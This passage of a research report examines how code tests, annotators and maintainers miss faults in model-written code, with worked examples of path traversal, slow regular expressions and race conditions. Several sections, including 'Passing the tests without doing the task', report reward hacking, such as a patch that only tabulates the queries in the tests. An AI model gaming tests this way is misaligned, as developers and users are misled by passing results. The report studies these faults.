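The repairs are also evidence that the faults were real. One task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac. If the program couldn't read an application's name, the test required `Sample`, but the instructions led models to return `Sample.app`. None of the systems Dan and colleagues tried had solved the task. Once the instructions said to remove `.app`, all five systems in the new trial solved it. To check such changes, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference fix wrote a solution from the revised instructions, and the change went ahead only if that solution passed.

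After the engineers removed the false negatives, the tests still accepted some wrong patches. The engineers had discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests instead of writing new tests for them. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for wrong patches that would pass the tests on 100 of the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark, and it found one for 23 of them. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries, but it only contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

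### What coverage and mutation testing measure

These audits need reference fixes, strong models and many hours of review. Programmers have two ways to judge a test suite that take less work. *Coverage* is the share of a program's code that runs during the tests, measured in lines (line coverage) or in the directions the program can take at each decision (branch coverage). In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many small changes to a program and counts how many of the altered versions, called mutants, fail at least one test.

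Here is a correct leap-year function:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A single test with the year 2024 runs the only line in the function's body, so line coverage is complete. Mutation testing is more demanding. A suite might test 2023 and 1900, which are not leap years, and 2024, which is.

| Change to the function | What the tests do |
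|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | The test with 2023 catches it |
| `or year % 400 == 0` disappears | All three tests miss it, but 2000 would catch it |
| `400` becomes `200` | All three tests miss it, but 1800 would catch it |
| `100` becomes `25` | No test can catch it |

The second and third mutants reveal gaps in the suite and suggest which years to add. With the fourth, the function still gives the right answer for every year, because any year divisible by both 4 and 25 is also divisible by 100. Mutants like this lower the score of even a perfect suite, and someone has to work out which surviving mutants matter.

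Neither method can reveal missing code. If the whole function is `return year % 4 == 0`, tests with 2023 and 2024 cover all of it and catch obvious changes to it, but neither result shows that the rule about centuries is missing. The methods also don't check whether the expected results are right or measure false negatives. For example, a suite that requires the name `get_annotation` could cover every line of the reference fix and catch every mutant, but still reject every correct repair that uses another name.

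Auditors can still use these methods to decide where to look. Yao and colleagues built agents that search each patch for branches the tests never run, then check whether the task requires what those branches do. The agents also use mutation testing to find behaviour that the tests don't check.

Rajan corrupted correct outputs rather than programs. He altered the reference results for 40 scientific computing tasks in 780 ways and ran them through the tasks' graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted tables in which other entries were not numbers. An agent given an hour to find a way around each grader had completed attempts on four of these five tasks and failed each time, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a grader is sound.

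### How to strengthen a suite

Developers often ask a language model to write additional tests, many of which are wrong. In Rajan's first attempt to repair weak suites, 65 of 105 model-written tests (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Some used the wrong import path, and others expected the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

Rajan first used a model judge to read each new test and decide whether it would stop the wrong patch it was written for. The judge gave 92 positive verdicts. Running the tests could settle 61 of them, and only 31 of those 61 were right. In the version without any check against the reference fix, the judge counted seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan therefore recommends running each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch.

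With checks of this kind, stronger suites catch a substantial share of wrong answers:

- *SWE-ABS*, a 2026 study that Rajan cites, rejected 19.71% of the model-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified.
- Zhang and colleagues turned examples of wrong behaviour into 493 tests for 143 tasks. These caught 25% of the false positives in a sample of passing patches from training.
- Rajan wrote working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong repairs that he had confirmed in SWE-smith.

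These percentages can't be used to rank the methods. Rajan's share is high because he wrote each test for a wrong repair he had already found, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured how well their tests worked on a wider set of patches.

Yao and colleagues argue that developers should write tests after seeing the answers, because nobody can foresee every mistake. Their cheaper method examines a random sample of answers in depth. When a new test exposes a mistake, the method runs that test on all the other answers to the same task, since they often share mistakes. On three benchmarks, this found 72.4% of the faulty answers that the full method had found, at 15.4% of the cost. For preference labelling, the developer would need to run each new test on both answers in a pair. Otherwise, the label would partly depend on which answer was inspected more closely.

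Stronger tests can also reject more correct code. The reference fix usually does things the task never required, so a test that compares every detail will reject answers that differ in reasonable ways. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study, *PatchDiff*, in which reviewers examined patches that behaved differently from the reference fix. The reviewers could confirm only 28.6% as incorrect and could not judge most of the others. *TestJack* therefore takes its requirements from the task description and uses the reference fix only to check the tests. Zhang and colleagues also discarded any new test that failed a patch they had not identified as wrong.

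To reduce false negatives, a developer can either relax the tests or add the missing requirement to the instructions. Dan and colleagues kept the tests and changed the instructions, provided this didn't give away the solution. Zhang and colleagues did much the same, but only 184 of their 588 attempts produced a task that passed a second audit. The developer has to change the instructions before the model writes its answers. If the answers already exist, as when someone labels a real user's conversation, adding a requirement would mean judging them by something neither model was told, so the developer has to relax the test or leave the pair unlabelled.

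## Which faults survive both a human check and a test run?

Checking code twice helps most when the two checks miss different faults. Suppose annotators accept 30% of wrong programs, close to the lower rate that Wen and colleagues measured, and the tests accept 20%. Of 1,000 wrong programs, 60 would pass both checks if the errors were independent, but 200 would pass if annotators missed everything the tests missed. The true number is probably between the two, because annotators and testers tend to try similar inputs, work from the same task description and use similar machines. Most of the faults below survive because of something the two checks have in common.

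### Rare inputs

This function should remove the last n items from a list:

```
def drop_last(items, n):
    return items[:-n]
```

Suppose a model writes a function that removes the last n items from a list by returning `items[:-n]`. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and n = 2, it correctly returns `[1, 2]`. For n = 0 it should return the whole list, but it returns an empty one, because −0 equals 0 and `items[:0]` contains nothing. A reader is unlikely to question `[:-n]` because it is so common in Python, and few people who test the function will try n = 0.

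Property-based testing would probably catch this fault. The tester writes a rule, such as that the result must be n items shorter than the input whenever n is no larger than the list, and a tool checks the rule on hundreds of generated inputs. The tester doesn't have to work out the expected result for each one. The rule is still incomplete, since a function that wrongly removed the first n items would also satisfy it.

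### A misread request

A shop owner asks for a function that gives "10% off orders over $100", and a model writes this:

```
def total(order):
    if order > 100:
        return order * 0.9
    return order
```

An order of $150 now costs $135. If the owner meant 10% off only the part above $100, it should cost $145. A model that writes its own test will probably write `assert total(150) == 135`, which passes. An annotator who understands the request the same way as the model will find the code, test and explanation consistent.

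The best protection is for someone, ideally the person who made the request, to write down a few expected prices before seeing any code. Comparing two answers also helps, but only if they are based on different interpretations of the request.

*DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark of code written from a specification alone, offers some evidence on tests that a model writes for itself. It compares two coding agents, OpenHands and Codex, both running GPT-5.4. OpenHands relied on its own tests and submitted its code once they passed, without checking the requirements. It revised its code on 15% of the Python problems, and on those it fell further behind Codex, by up to 6 percentage points. The researchers don't extend this finding to projects that already have tests and human feedback.

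### Security holes

Functional tests check that a program does what it should. A security hole lets someone do something the program shouldn't allow, so the program can pass every functional test and still be insecure.

A well-studied example comes from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, who gave 47 people a set of short programming tasks. One task was to write a Python function that opens a file but refuses access to anything outside the directory `/safedir`. McAleese and colleagues later used the same task to demonstrate their code-reviewing model, with an answer from ChatGPT that works like this simplified version:

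```
import os

def get_file_object(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("Access denied")
    return open(full_path)
```

`abspath` produces a complete path and removes any `..`, which means "go up one directory". The next line checks whether the path starts with the right characters. The table shows the results for five existing files.

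| Path | What the function does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | Opens it | Yes |
| `/etc/passwd` | Refuses | Yes |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | Refuses, because `abspath` shortens the path to `/etc/passwd` | Yes |
| `/safedir-old/salaries.txt` | Opens it | No |
| `/safedir/link`, a symbolic link that points to `/etc/passwd` | Opens it | No |

The code accepts the fourth path because `/safedir-old` also starts with `/safedir`. A reader can easily miss this because the code closely follows the wording of the task. A tester who knows a little about security will probably try the third path and be reassured when the code correctly refuses it.

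Even a tester who thinks of the fourth path can miss the fault. If `/safedir-old` doesn't exist on the test machine, `open` fails with a missing-file error, and a test that counts any error as a refusal will pass. The tester has to create the neighbouring directory, put a file in it and check that the function refuses for the right reason.

The reviewing model's comment identified both problems, similar directory names and symbolic links, and recommended `os.path.commonpath`. This function compares whole directory names, so it fixes the fourth path. It doesn't fix the fifth, because it looks only at the text of the paths and never follows links. The check also needs `os.path.realpath`, which does follow them:

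```
    safe_dir = os.path.realpath("/safedir")
    full_path = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([full_path, safe_dir]) != safe_dir:
        raise PermissionError("Access denied")
```

An attacker who can write to `/safedir` might still replace a file with a link between the check and the call to `open`. An annotator who accepted the reviewing model's advice without testing it would have approved a partial repair.

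The same mistake has reached released software. Anthropic publishes a program that gives AI assistants access to directories a user has approved. According to a security researcher's account, Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, approving `/mnt/finance/data` also opened `/mnt/finance/data-archived`, because the program checked only whether a path began with the approved one. Anthropic fixed the fault in 2025. *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the fault's severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10.

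Security specialists call this type of fault path traversal. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short programming tasks with separate tests for function and security. On the path traversal tasks, the newest flagship models from OpenAI and DeepSeek did much better than their predecessors, but at least half of the working programs from each of the other newest models were insecure.

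### How often working code is insecure

Other studies cover larger programs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, includes results from BaxBench, in which models write complete server applications and researchers then attack them. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested coding agents on tasks in real software projects. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six leading models without mentioning security in the instructions. The table also includes *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), which used CWEval.

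| Study | Who wrote the code | Working programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Four open-weight models | 29.2% |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 30% |
| *Beyond Passing Tests* | Models tested on BaxBench | About half |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 72% |
| *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.3% |

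The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol are derived from the published totals. For example, in the test by Wu and colleagues, 89.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs worked, but only 24.7% both worked and were secure.

The share of programs that work but are insecure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On CWEval, 13% of all the programs GPT-5.6 Sol wrote were working but insecure, compared with 64% on the tasks of Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues found that agents produced secure, working code at least as often when they rebuilt part of a project as when they filled in a single function, so program length is not the obvious explanation. But the researchers took their tasks from places where real projects had contained vulnerabilities, and for most of the tasks they favoured large repairs in large projects. The percentages therefore show how often models write insecure code on tasks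 with a known risk of vulnerabilities, and ordinary requests probably carry that risk less often.

In one task, the open-weight model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java class that imports data from an uploaded archive in YAML, a text format for structured data. Kimi-K3 wrote 207 lines of code and a test program, which grew to 33 checks after Kimi-K3 found and fixed a problem with damaged archives. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The YAML reader it chose lets a file specify which Java objects to create, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe version of the same reader.

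An annotator could run that program for an hour with ordinary archives and see nothing wrong, because a tester has to upload a malicious file to find the hole. Automatic scanners, which search code for known dangerous patterns, take less effort but can miss a lot. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, SecurityEval, in which a scanner found the expected weakness in 18.46% of GitHub Copilot's code samples and human inspectors found it in 73.84%.

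Some security flaws depend on rules that nobody wrote down. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the six models produced secure, working code in 34.3% of attempts when the risk was a memory error, and in 0.7% when the risk was revealing private information. A programmer can usually prevent a memory error with a check next to the faulty line. But a function that returns a customer's record may also return a password reset code, and neither the code nor a functional test shows which fields are private, so someone has to state that rule before anyone can test it.

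Adding one sentence asking for secure code to the request raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure, working programs from 24.7% to 46.2%. The added sentence did little to reduce weaknesses involving private information, but it substantially reduced other weaknesses.

Security tests alone are not enough either. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, one program passed its security test but rejected valid lists of preferred languages such as `en-US, en; q=0.9`. A harness has to run both functional and security tests on the same program. Even then, both answers in a pair may be faulty. For 252 of their 450 tasks, Wu and colleagues found that none of the six models wrote a program that both worked and was secure.

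### Slow on large inputs

Here is a correct function that removes duplicates from a list:

```
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

For every new item, the program searches the list it has built so far. A thousand different items require about 500,000 comparisons, which take a moment, but a million require about 500 billion, which take hours. The alternative `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` finishes in well under a second because it looks up each item directly, although it can't handle items that are themselves lists.

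Typical tests use short lists, and the slow version is arguably easier to read. CodePrefBench's developers had trouble with such differences and ranked one in five efficiency pairs the wrong way round. A time limit in the harness helps only if the tests include a large input. The tester can also double the length of the input and time both runs. The time should roughly double, but for `unique` it will roughly quadruple.

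Newer models can introduce slow code that older ones avoided. Santos de Moura and colleagues found this in the latest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek on tasks that involve searching text. Code from earlier models searched for exactly what the user typed, but code from the newer ones treated it as a regular expression, a small language for describing patterns. An attacker can then enter the pattern `(a+)+$` and search a text of 30 a's followed by a b. There are more than 500 million ways to split the a's into groups, and a simple search program may try them all before it stops. Ordinary tests still pass because searches for ordinary words work.

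### Timing, dates and machines

A ticket shop might contain this code:

```
if tickets_left > 0:
    tickets_left = tickets_left - 1
    send_ticket(customer)
```

Code that checks whether a ticket is left and then subtracts one works whenever customers arrive one at a time. If two people request the last ticket at once, both checks can happen before either subtraction, and both people receive a ticket. Each line is right by itself, so a reader has to imagine two copies running together to see the fault. A test that sends many simultaneous requests may also miss it, because the overlap might last less than a thousandth of a second. A more reliable test pauses the first request just after the check and lets the second one through. The usual fix is a lock, which makes the second request wait.

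Other faults depend on the date. The Python expression `today.replace(year=today.year + 1)` gives the same day next year, except on 29 February, when it crashes because next year has no such day. An annotator who runs it on any other date will see it work. Testers can catch this by substituting 29 February for the computer's current date.

Some faults also depend on the machine. A program that opens `data.csv` when the file is called `Data.csv` will usually work on a Mac and fail on a Linux server. To catch this, someone has to run the program on the kind of machine the user has, which may not be the kind the harness uses.

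There is little evidence on how common these faults are in model-written code. The security experts who worked with Wu and colleagues examined 20 failed attempts by each of the six models. Most of the failures by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came from problems in running the code, including slow regular expressions, web pages whose drawing time grew with the square of their size, and deadlocks, where parts of a program wait for each other forever. The experts chose only failed attempts, so their findings don't show how often these faults occur in code in general.

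### Errors hidden behind plausible output

The next function converts dollars to euros at today's rate:

```
def to_euros(dollars):
    try:
        rate = fetch_rate("USD", "EUR")
    except Exception:
        rate = 0.92
    return dollars * rate
```

If the exchange-rate service is unavailable, the function uses 0.92 without reporting the failure. The result looks reasonable, so someone who runs the code has no reason to suspect a problem. Reviewers may approve of the `try` and `except` lines, because handling errors is normally good practice.

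A harness can make the comparison worse if its sandbox has no internet access. This program then prints a believable amount, while a program that reports the failed connection prints an error message. An annotator who sees only the two outputs will probably prefer the program that printed an amount. A tester can catch the fault by switching off the service and requiring an error or a clear warning. Reviewers can also search for every `except` block that returns an ordinary value.

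In the same audit, Wu and colleagues' experts found that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, sometimes wrote security checks that its program never called. A reader who sees the check's name and sensible contents may assume that it runs. A coverage report would show that its lines never execute.

### Interfaces that fail when someone uses them

Running a web page reveals much more than reading its code. Zhuo and colleagues describe two versions of a gallery website whose code looked equally reasonable, but only one produced a good grid of pictures when it ran. Even when the page is running, faults in what it does may not be visible on the first screen.

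A delete button on a to-do list can work when the full list is showing but remove the wrong entry when the list is filtered. For example, a user whose list contains milk, bread and eggs has already bought the milk, so she filters the list to show only bread and eggs. When she deletes bread, the page removes milk instead, because bread is first on the screen but milk is first in the full list.

A screenshot can't show a fault that appears only when someone deletes an entry while a filter is on, and a voter who spends half a minute on the page may never combine the two features. Separate tests of the filter and the delete button would both pass. A script that controls a browser could catch the fault by applying the filter, deleting an entry, removing the filter and checking what remains. The same script should reload the page, because a form can display "Saved" without storing anything.

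### Damage elsewhere in the codebase

A user asks for a report that sorts by date. The model changes a shared function, `format_date`, to return `2026-10-07` instead of `07/10/2026`. The report now sorts correctly and its test passes. But another part of the project uses the same function to prepare payments, and the bank rejects the new format.

An annotator usually sees only the changed lines, which are correct for the report, and running the report doesn't run the payment code. Someone can catch the fault by finding every place that calls the function, running the project's full test suite, or comparing the output of the other parts that call it before and after the change. The full suite helps only if it covers the payment code, and those tests may be missing because the bank is an outside service.

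Zhang and colleagues' rough figure of 26.1% for SWE-Gym is still the closest estimate of how common this is, because their rule counted only patches that changed behaviour the original repair had left unchanged.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Models trained or graded on tests sometimes satisfy the tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The result can be especially hard to notice because the program passes.

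*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. It then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, as a real user would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did less well on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The gap may include honest mistakes as well as reward hacking, because a program can handle two features separately but fail when they are used together, as the to-do list does.

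*EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking was far more common on ambiguous problems. Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less often, though the researchers could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder problems.

The overall rate of reward hacking is uncertain. In the earlier studies, between 0.9% and 34.4% of the software repairs that passed their tests were wrong, but these figures include ordinary mistakes, so the share due to reward hacking should be smaller. Hidden tests can catch some of it, and so can a reader who checks whether the code would work for inputs that the tests don't contain.

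### Would the project's maintainers accept the code?

Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes enter a software project. They know the project much better than an annotator does, so their reviews can reveal faults that tests miss. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has published two studies of what such reviews find.

In the smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts. After excluding attempts in which the model had found the original solution online, METR's staff reviewed one patch for each of the 15 remaining tasks. None of the patches was ready to use.

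Only four of the reviewed patches had passed the tests. One of them still had an error in its core functionality. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other code quality problems. METR estimated that a programmer would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken. These figures illustrate the problem, but four patches are too few to measure how common it is.

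METR (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks, along with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have accepted 68% of the human patches.

The maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the model-written patches that had passed the tests. Because reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, METR divided these acceptance rates by the 68% acceptance rate for human-written patches. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still reject about half of the passing patches.

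METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met a similar standard, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests. Disagreement over finishing touches therefore doesn't explain the whole gap.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem or had a bug, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Poor quality meant, for example, that the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Tests should ideally have caught the first two kinds of fault, but code rejected for poor quality may still work correctly.

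METR checked whether maintainers would have accepted 31 patches that had failed the tests. Only one of the 27 tasks involved had a patch wrongly rejected by the tests. That rate is much lower than OpenAI's audit would suggest, but METR did not choose the patches at random. Any such errors would change the models' total scores but not the share of passing patches that maintainers refused.

The conditions were also less favourable than in real projects, because the maintainers could not use their normal automatic checks and the models, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

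The reasons for rejection were already changing across the models METR tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had errors in their core functionality. More of Claude Opus 4's patches were rejected only for poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

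## What decides the preference when both programs work?

Tests can't rank two programs that both pass or both fail. If a model's programs pass 90% of the time and the results are independent, tests can rank only 18% of pairs. As models improve, more labels therefore depend on how readable and how long the code is, how well the answer explains it, whether it follows the instructions, or the annotator's taste.

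### How far do programmers agree about style?

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, hired 73 people with computer science degrees and software engineering backgrounds to judge 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair were for the same problem, and each pair varied one of four qualities: amount of commenting, division into separate functions (modularity), growth in running time or memory on larger inputs (complexity), or readability. Three people rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. In a pilot, they spent about 40 seconds on each pair, so the ratings are closer to first impressions than to code reviews.

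For commenting and modularity, the researchers had a small model rewrite existing programs, then ran both versions and compared the output. This can't reveal a bug that the two versions share, so "both programs work" often means only that nobody has found a difference between them. The Fibonacci function in the paper's illustration, for example, rejects any n below 0 but doesn't handle n = 0, where it calls itself with −1 and −2 and crashes.

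Two experts who rated the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, with averages ranging from 1.49 for readability to 1.93 for commenting. Random ratings on the six-point scale would differ by 1.94 on average. This comparison is rough, because ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale would differ by more than 1.94 by chance, but agreement about commenting can't have been strong. Mokhova and colleagues chose not to calculate a standard agreement score because they consider these preferences subjective.

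Five models then rated the same pairs. Their average distance from the experts' mean rating ranged from 1.25 points for Qwen3-Coder-30B to 1.89 for DeepSeek-GRM-16B, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.49 and GPT-5 mini at 1.85. A model can be close to the experts' mean even when the experts disagree widely, so Qwen's score doesn't show that it agrees with the experts better than they agree with each other. If three experts give 0, 2 and 5, they differ from one another by 3.33 points on average, but a model that gives 2 is only 0.33 from their mean.

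Rank correlation is a better guide because it measures whether a model's ratings rise and fall with the experts'. Claude scored 0.447 and Qwen 0.416. For readability, Qwen scored only 0.022, even though its ratings were, on average, the closest to the experts' of the five models. Its ratings stayed near the experts' average but did not track which program the experts preferred.

The models' choices between descriptions were also inconsistent with their choices between programs. When GPT-5 mini chose between two descriptions, such as "minimal" and "extensive" commenting, and then between the matching programs, its choices agreed 25% of the time. Claude's agreed 27% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

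One of the study's examples of poor reasoning by a model shows how hard it is to call a preference wrong. GPT-5 mini strongly preferred bubble sort, a simple method that becomes very slow on long lists, to merge sort, which is normally much faster. Its stated reason was that this merge sort wasted time copying lists. In the published ratings, two of the three experts also preferred the bubble sort.

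### What instructions do annotators follow?

A developer can reduce such disagreement by telling annotators what to value. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons, 8,857 of them involving code, and includes the annotators' instructions. Three to five people with work experience in software engineering compared each pair of coding answers. They rated one as slightly better, better or much better, or marked both as invalid, and gave a short reason. They could search the web but not use AI tools. The criteria in the guidelines include having enough comments and following an established style, but the guidelines don't mention running the code.

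Annotators had to rank answers first by overall helpfulness, then by correctness and completeness, then by clarity. Following the user's instructions counted as part of correctness. Annotators were to consider length only when two answers were otherwise tied, and then to slightly prefer the shorter one.

Under that last rule, an annotator who misses the bug in `n_lists` will choose the faulty version because it is shorter.

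Wang and colleagues also searched the annotators' written reasons for keywords. For code, 55.1% of the reasons contained a word associated with correctness, 54.0% a word associated with clarity, and 38.0% a word associated with length or detail. A keyword search misses reasons phrased in other ways, but clarity seems to have come up about as often as correctness.

The reported agreement on code is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.897, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers calculated it after keeping only the three closest ratings for each pair and dropping pairs where even those were more than two points apart. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, while Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the filtered preference version of HelpSteer2. The two figures may not cover the same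 pairs, but filtering probably explains most of the gap.

Filtering can also remove the only correct rating. Suppose three people miss a rare bug and rate the faulty program slightly better, while a fourth runs the code, finds the bug and rates the other program much better. The filter discards the fourth rating and keeps the other three, which all agree.

### How much do tests and instructions explain?

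An instruction about style is easier to judge than style in general, because a program can often check whether code follows it. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compiled 30 such instructions for *SWE-IF*, a Google study first circulated as *Vibe Checker*, including limits on the length of each line and the number of branches in each function. Each instruction has an automatic pass-or-fail check. The researchers added five instructions to each of 2,195 programming problems and tested 31 models.

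The extra instructions didn't change what the programs had to compute, but the models' pass rates on the original tests fell by about 6% of their previous level. The models also had difficulty following all five instructions. When they received all five in a single request, Claude 4 Opus had the best result on everyday programming tasks, at 46.75%.

Zhong and colleagues then compared the models' results with their coding ratings on LMArena, which come from more than 800,000 human votes. They combined the two measures as

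α × (instruction score) + (1 − α) × (test score)

and looked for the value of α that best matched the ratings. A mixture always did better than either score alone. On everyday tasks, the best α was 0.4 for Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores, and 0.7 for Spearman correlation, which compares only their order. Taken separately, the instruction score predicted the order of the models better than the test score on everyday tasks, and the test score did better on contest problems.

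These weights don't measure how much correctness a voter would give up for a well-followed instruction. The study compared whole models, not pairs of answers, and a strong model may follow instructions well but win votes for other reasons. The best weight also depends on how widely each score varies between models. It changes from 0.4 to 0.7 depending on which correlation is used, which is a reason not to treat either value as precise.

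In the study's simplest example, a user asks for a Fibonacci function that uses a `for` loop, and the model writes a recursive one that passes every test. The program still breaks the specification because the user asked for the loop, and a harness can detect this as reliably as a wrong result. A developer who treats the missing loop as a matter of taste leaves an avoidable error in the labels.

### Three rules for combining correctness and preference

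The simplest way to combine test results with preferences is to put correctness first and use preference only to break ties. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a version of this for training rewards. An automatic check divides the answers into correct and incorrect, and a reward model's scores can move an answer only within its group. The limit is there because the reward model makes mistakes. In sets that contained both correct and incorrect answers, it scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 79% of the time on average. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) applies a similar limit to models that work in several steps, so that good intermediate steps can't earn a positive reward if the final answer is wrong. Both are general training methods, so the figures may differ for code.

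Another option is a weighted score. If c is correctness, q is quality and w is the weight on quality, each between 0 and 1, the score is

S = (1 − w)c + wq

A developer can also store a separate label for each quality and decide later how to combine them. *Themis* (2026), a study of reward models for code, uses five: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security.

The three rules can disagree about the same pair. Suppose a user asks for a function that adds the right ending to a number, as in 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th. This program is correct but hard to follow:

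```
def ordinal(n):
    i = (n // 10 % 10 != 1) * (n % 10 < 4) * (n % 10)
    return str(n) + "thstndrd"[2 * i:2 * i + 2]
```

This one is much clearer:

```
def ordinal(n):
    """Return n with its English ending, such as 22nd."""
    if n in (11, 12, 13):
        return f"{n}th"
    endings = {1: "st", 2: "nd", 3: "rd"}
    return f"{n}{endings.get(n % 10, 'th')}"
```

The clear program handles 11, 12 and 13 correctly but not larger numbers with the same endings, so it returns "111st" for 111. It is right for every number from 1 to 100 and wrong for 27 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Suppose an annotator rates readability at 0.2 for the opaque program and 0.9 for the clear one. The table shows which program wins, using Zhong and colleagues' two values of α as example values of w.

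| Rule | Tests cover 1 to 100 | Tests cover 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness first | Clear | Opaque |
| Weighted, w = 0.4, pass or fail | Clear | Opaque |
| Weighted, w = 0.7, pass or fail | Clear | Clear |
| Weighted, w = 0.4, share of tests passed | Clear | Clear |
| Separate labels | Correctness: tie. Readability: clear | Correctness: opaque. Readability: clear |

When the tests stop at 100, every rule that picks a winner picks the program with the bug, so the choice of rule matters only after someone has found the bug.

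With the longer suite, the result depends on how the developer measures correctness, c. If c is pass or fail, the clear program scores 0 for correctness and wins only if w is above 0.59. If c is the share of tests passed, the clear program scores 0.973 for correctness and wins if w is above about 0.04. A developer who switches to the share of tests passed, perhaps to get more labels from hard problems, may therefore unintentionally let readability outweigh almost any rare bug. When c is pass or fail and w is below 0.5, the weighted score always ranks a passing program above a failing one, as the correctness-first rule does.

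The NVIDIA guidelines don't fully settle this pair either. The rating "much better" applies when one answer is entirely correct and the other has a major mistake, but also when the answers differ greatly in readability. Correctness ranks above clarity, but overall helpfulness includes both and ranks above them. Annotators who disagree about whether "111st" is a major mistake could reasonably choose different winners.

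### Should a clearer program win despite a small bug?

There are good reasons to prefer the clear program. If the user wants to print the days of the month, the function will never receive 111. If the user does need larger numbers, changing `n in` to `n % 100 in` fixes the clear program, whereas anyone modifying the opaque one must first work out what it does. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some patches for poor quality even though they had passed the tests, so clarity has practical value to people who maintain code.

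A strict correctness-first rule also gives too much weight to faulty tests. In the SWE-Gym task whose tests required an exact warning text, an unreadable repair with that text would rank above a clear repair without it, however strongly annotators preferred the clear one.

On the other hand, a user can see that the opaque program is hard to read and ask for a clearer version. The rare bug in the clear program stays hidden until it causes trouble, so the user has no reason to ask about 111. Annotators who reward clear code with hidden bugs also reward the model for looking right, which Wen and colleagues' annotators already had difficulty distinguishing from being right.

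How often a bug appears is also a poor measure of its harm. The file-access function that treated `/safedir-old` as `/safedir` gave the right result for nearly every path, but an attacker would choose a path it got wrong.

Test results are also more reliable evidence than judgements about style. Anyone can run `ordinal(111)` and get the same wrong result, whereas the experts in Mokhova and colleagues' study often disagreed about style. So when a test exposes a bug on an input the request clearly covers, correctness should decide the label. When the test requires something not mentioned in the request, the annotator's preference is probably the better evidence.

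A developer can avoid the trade-off by repairing the clear program and pairing the repaired version with each of the two originals. It differs from the original clear program only in correctness, and from the opaque program mainly in readability, since both are correct. The repaired version should win both comparisons, so neither label rewards a bug or code that is hard to read.

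## Can another model do the checking?

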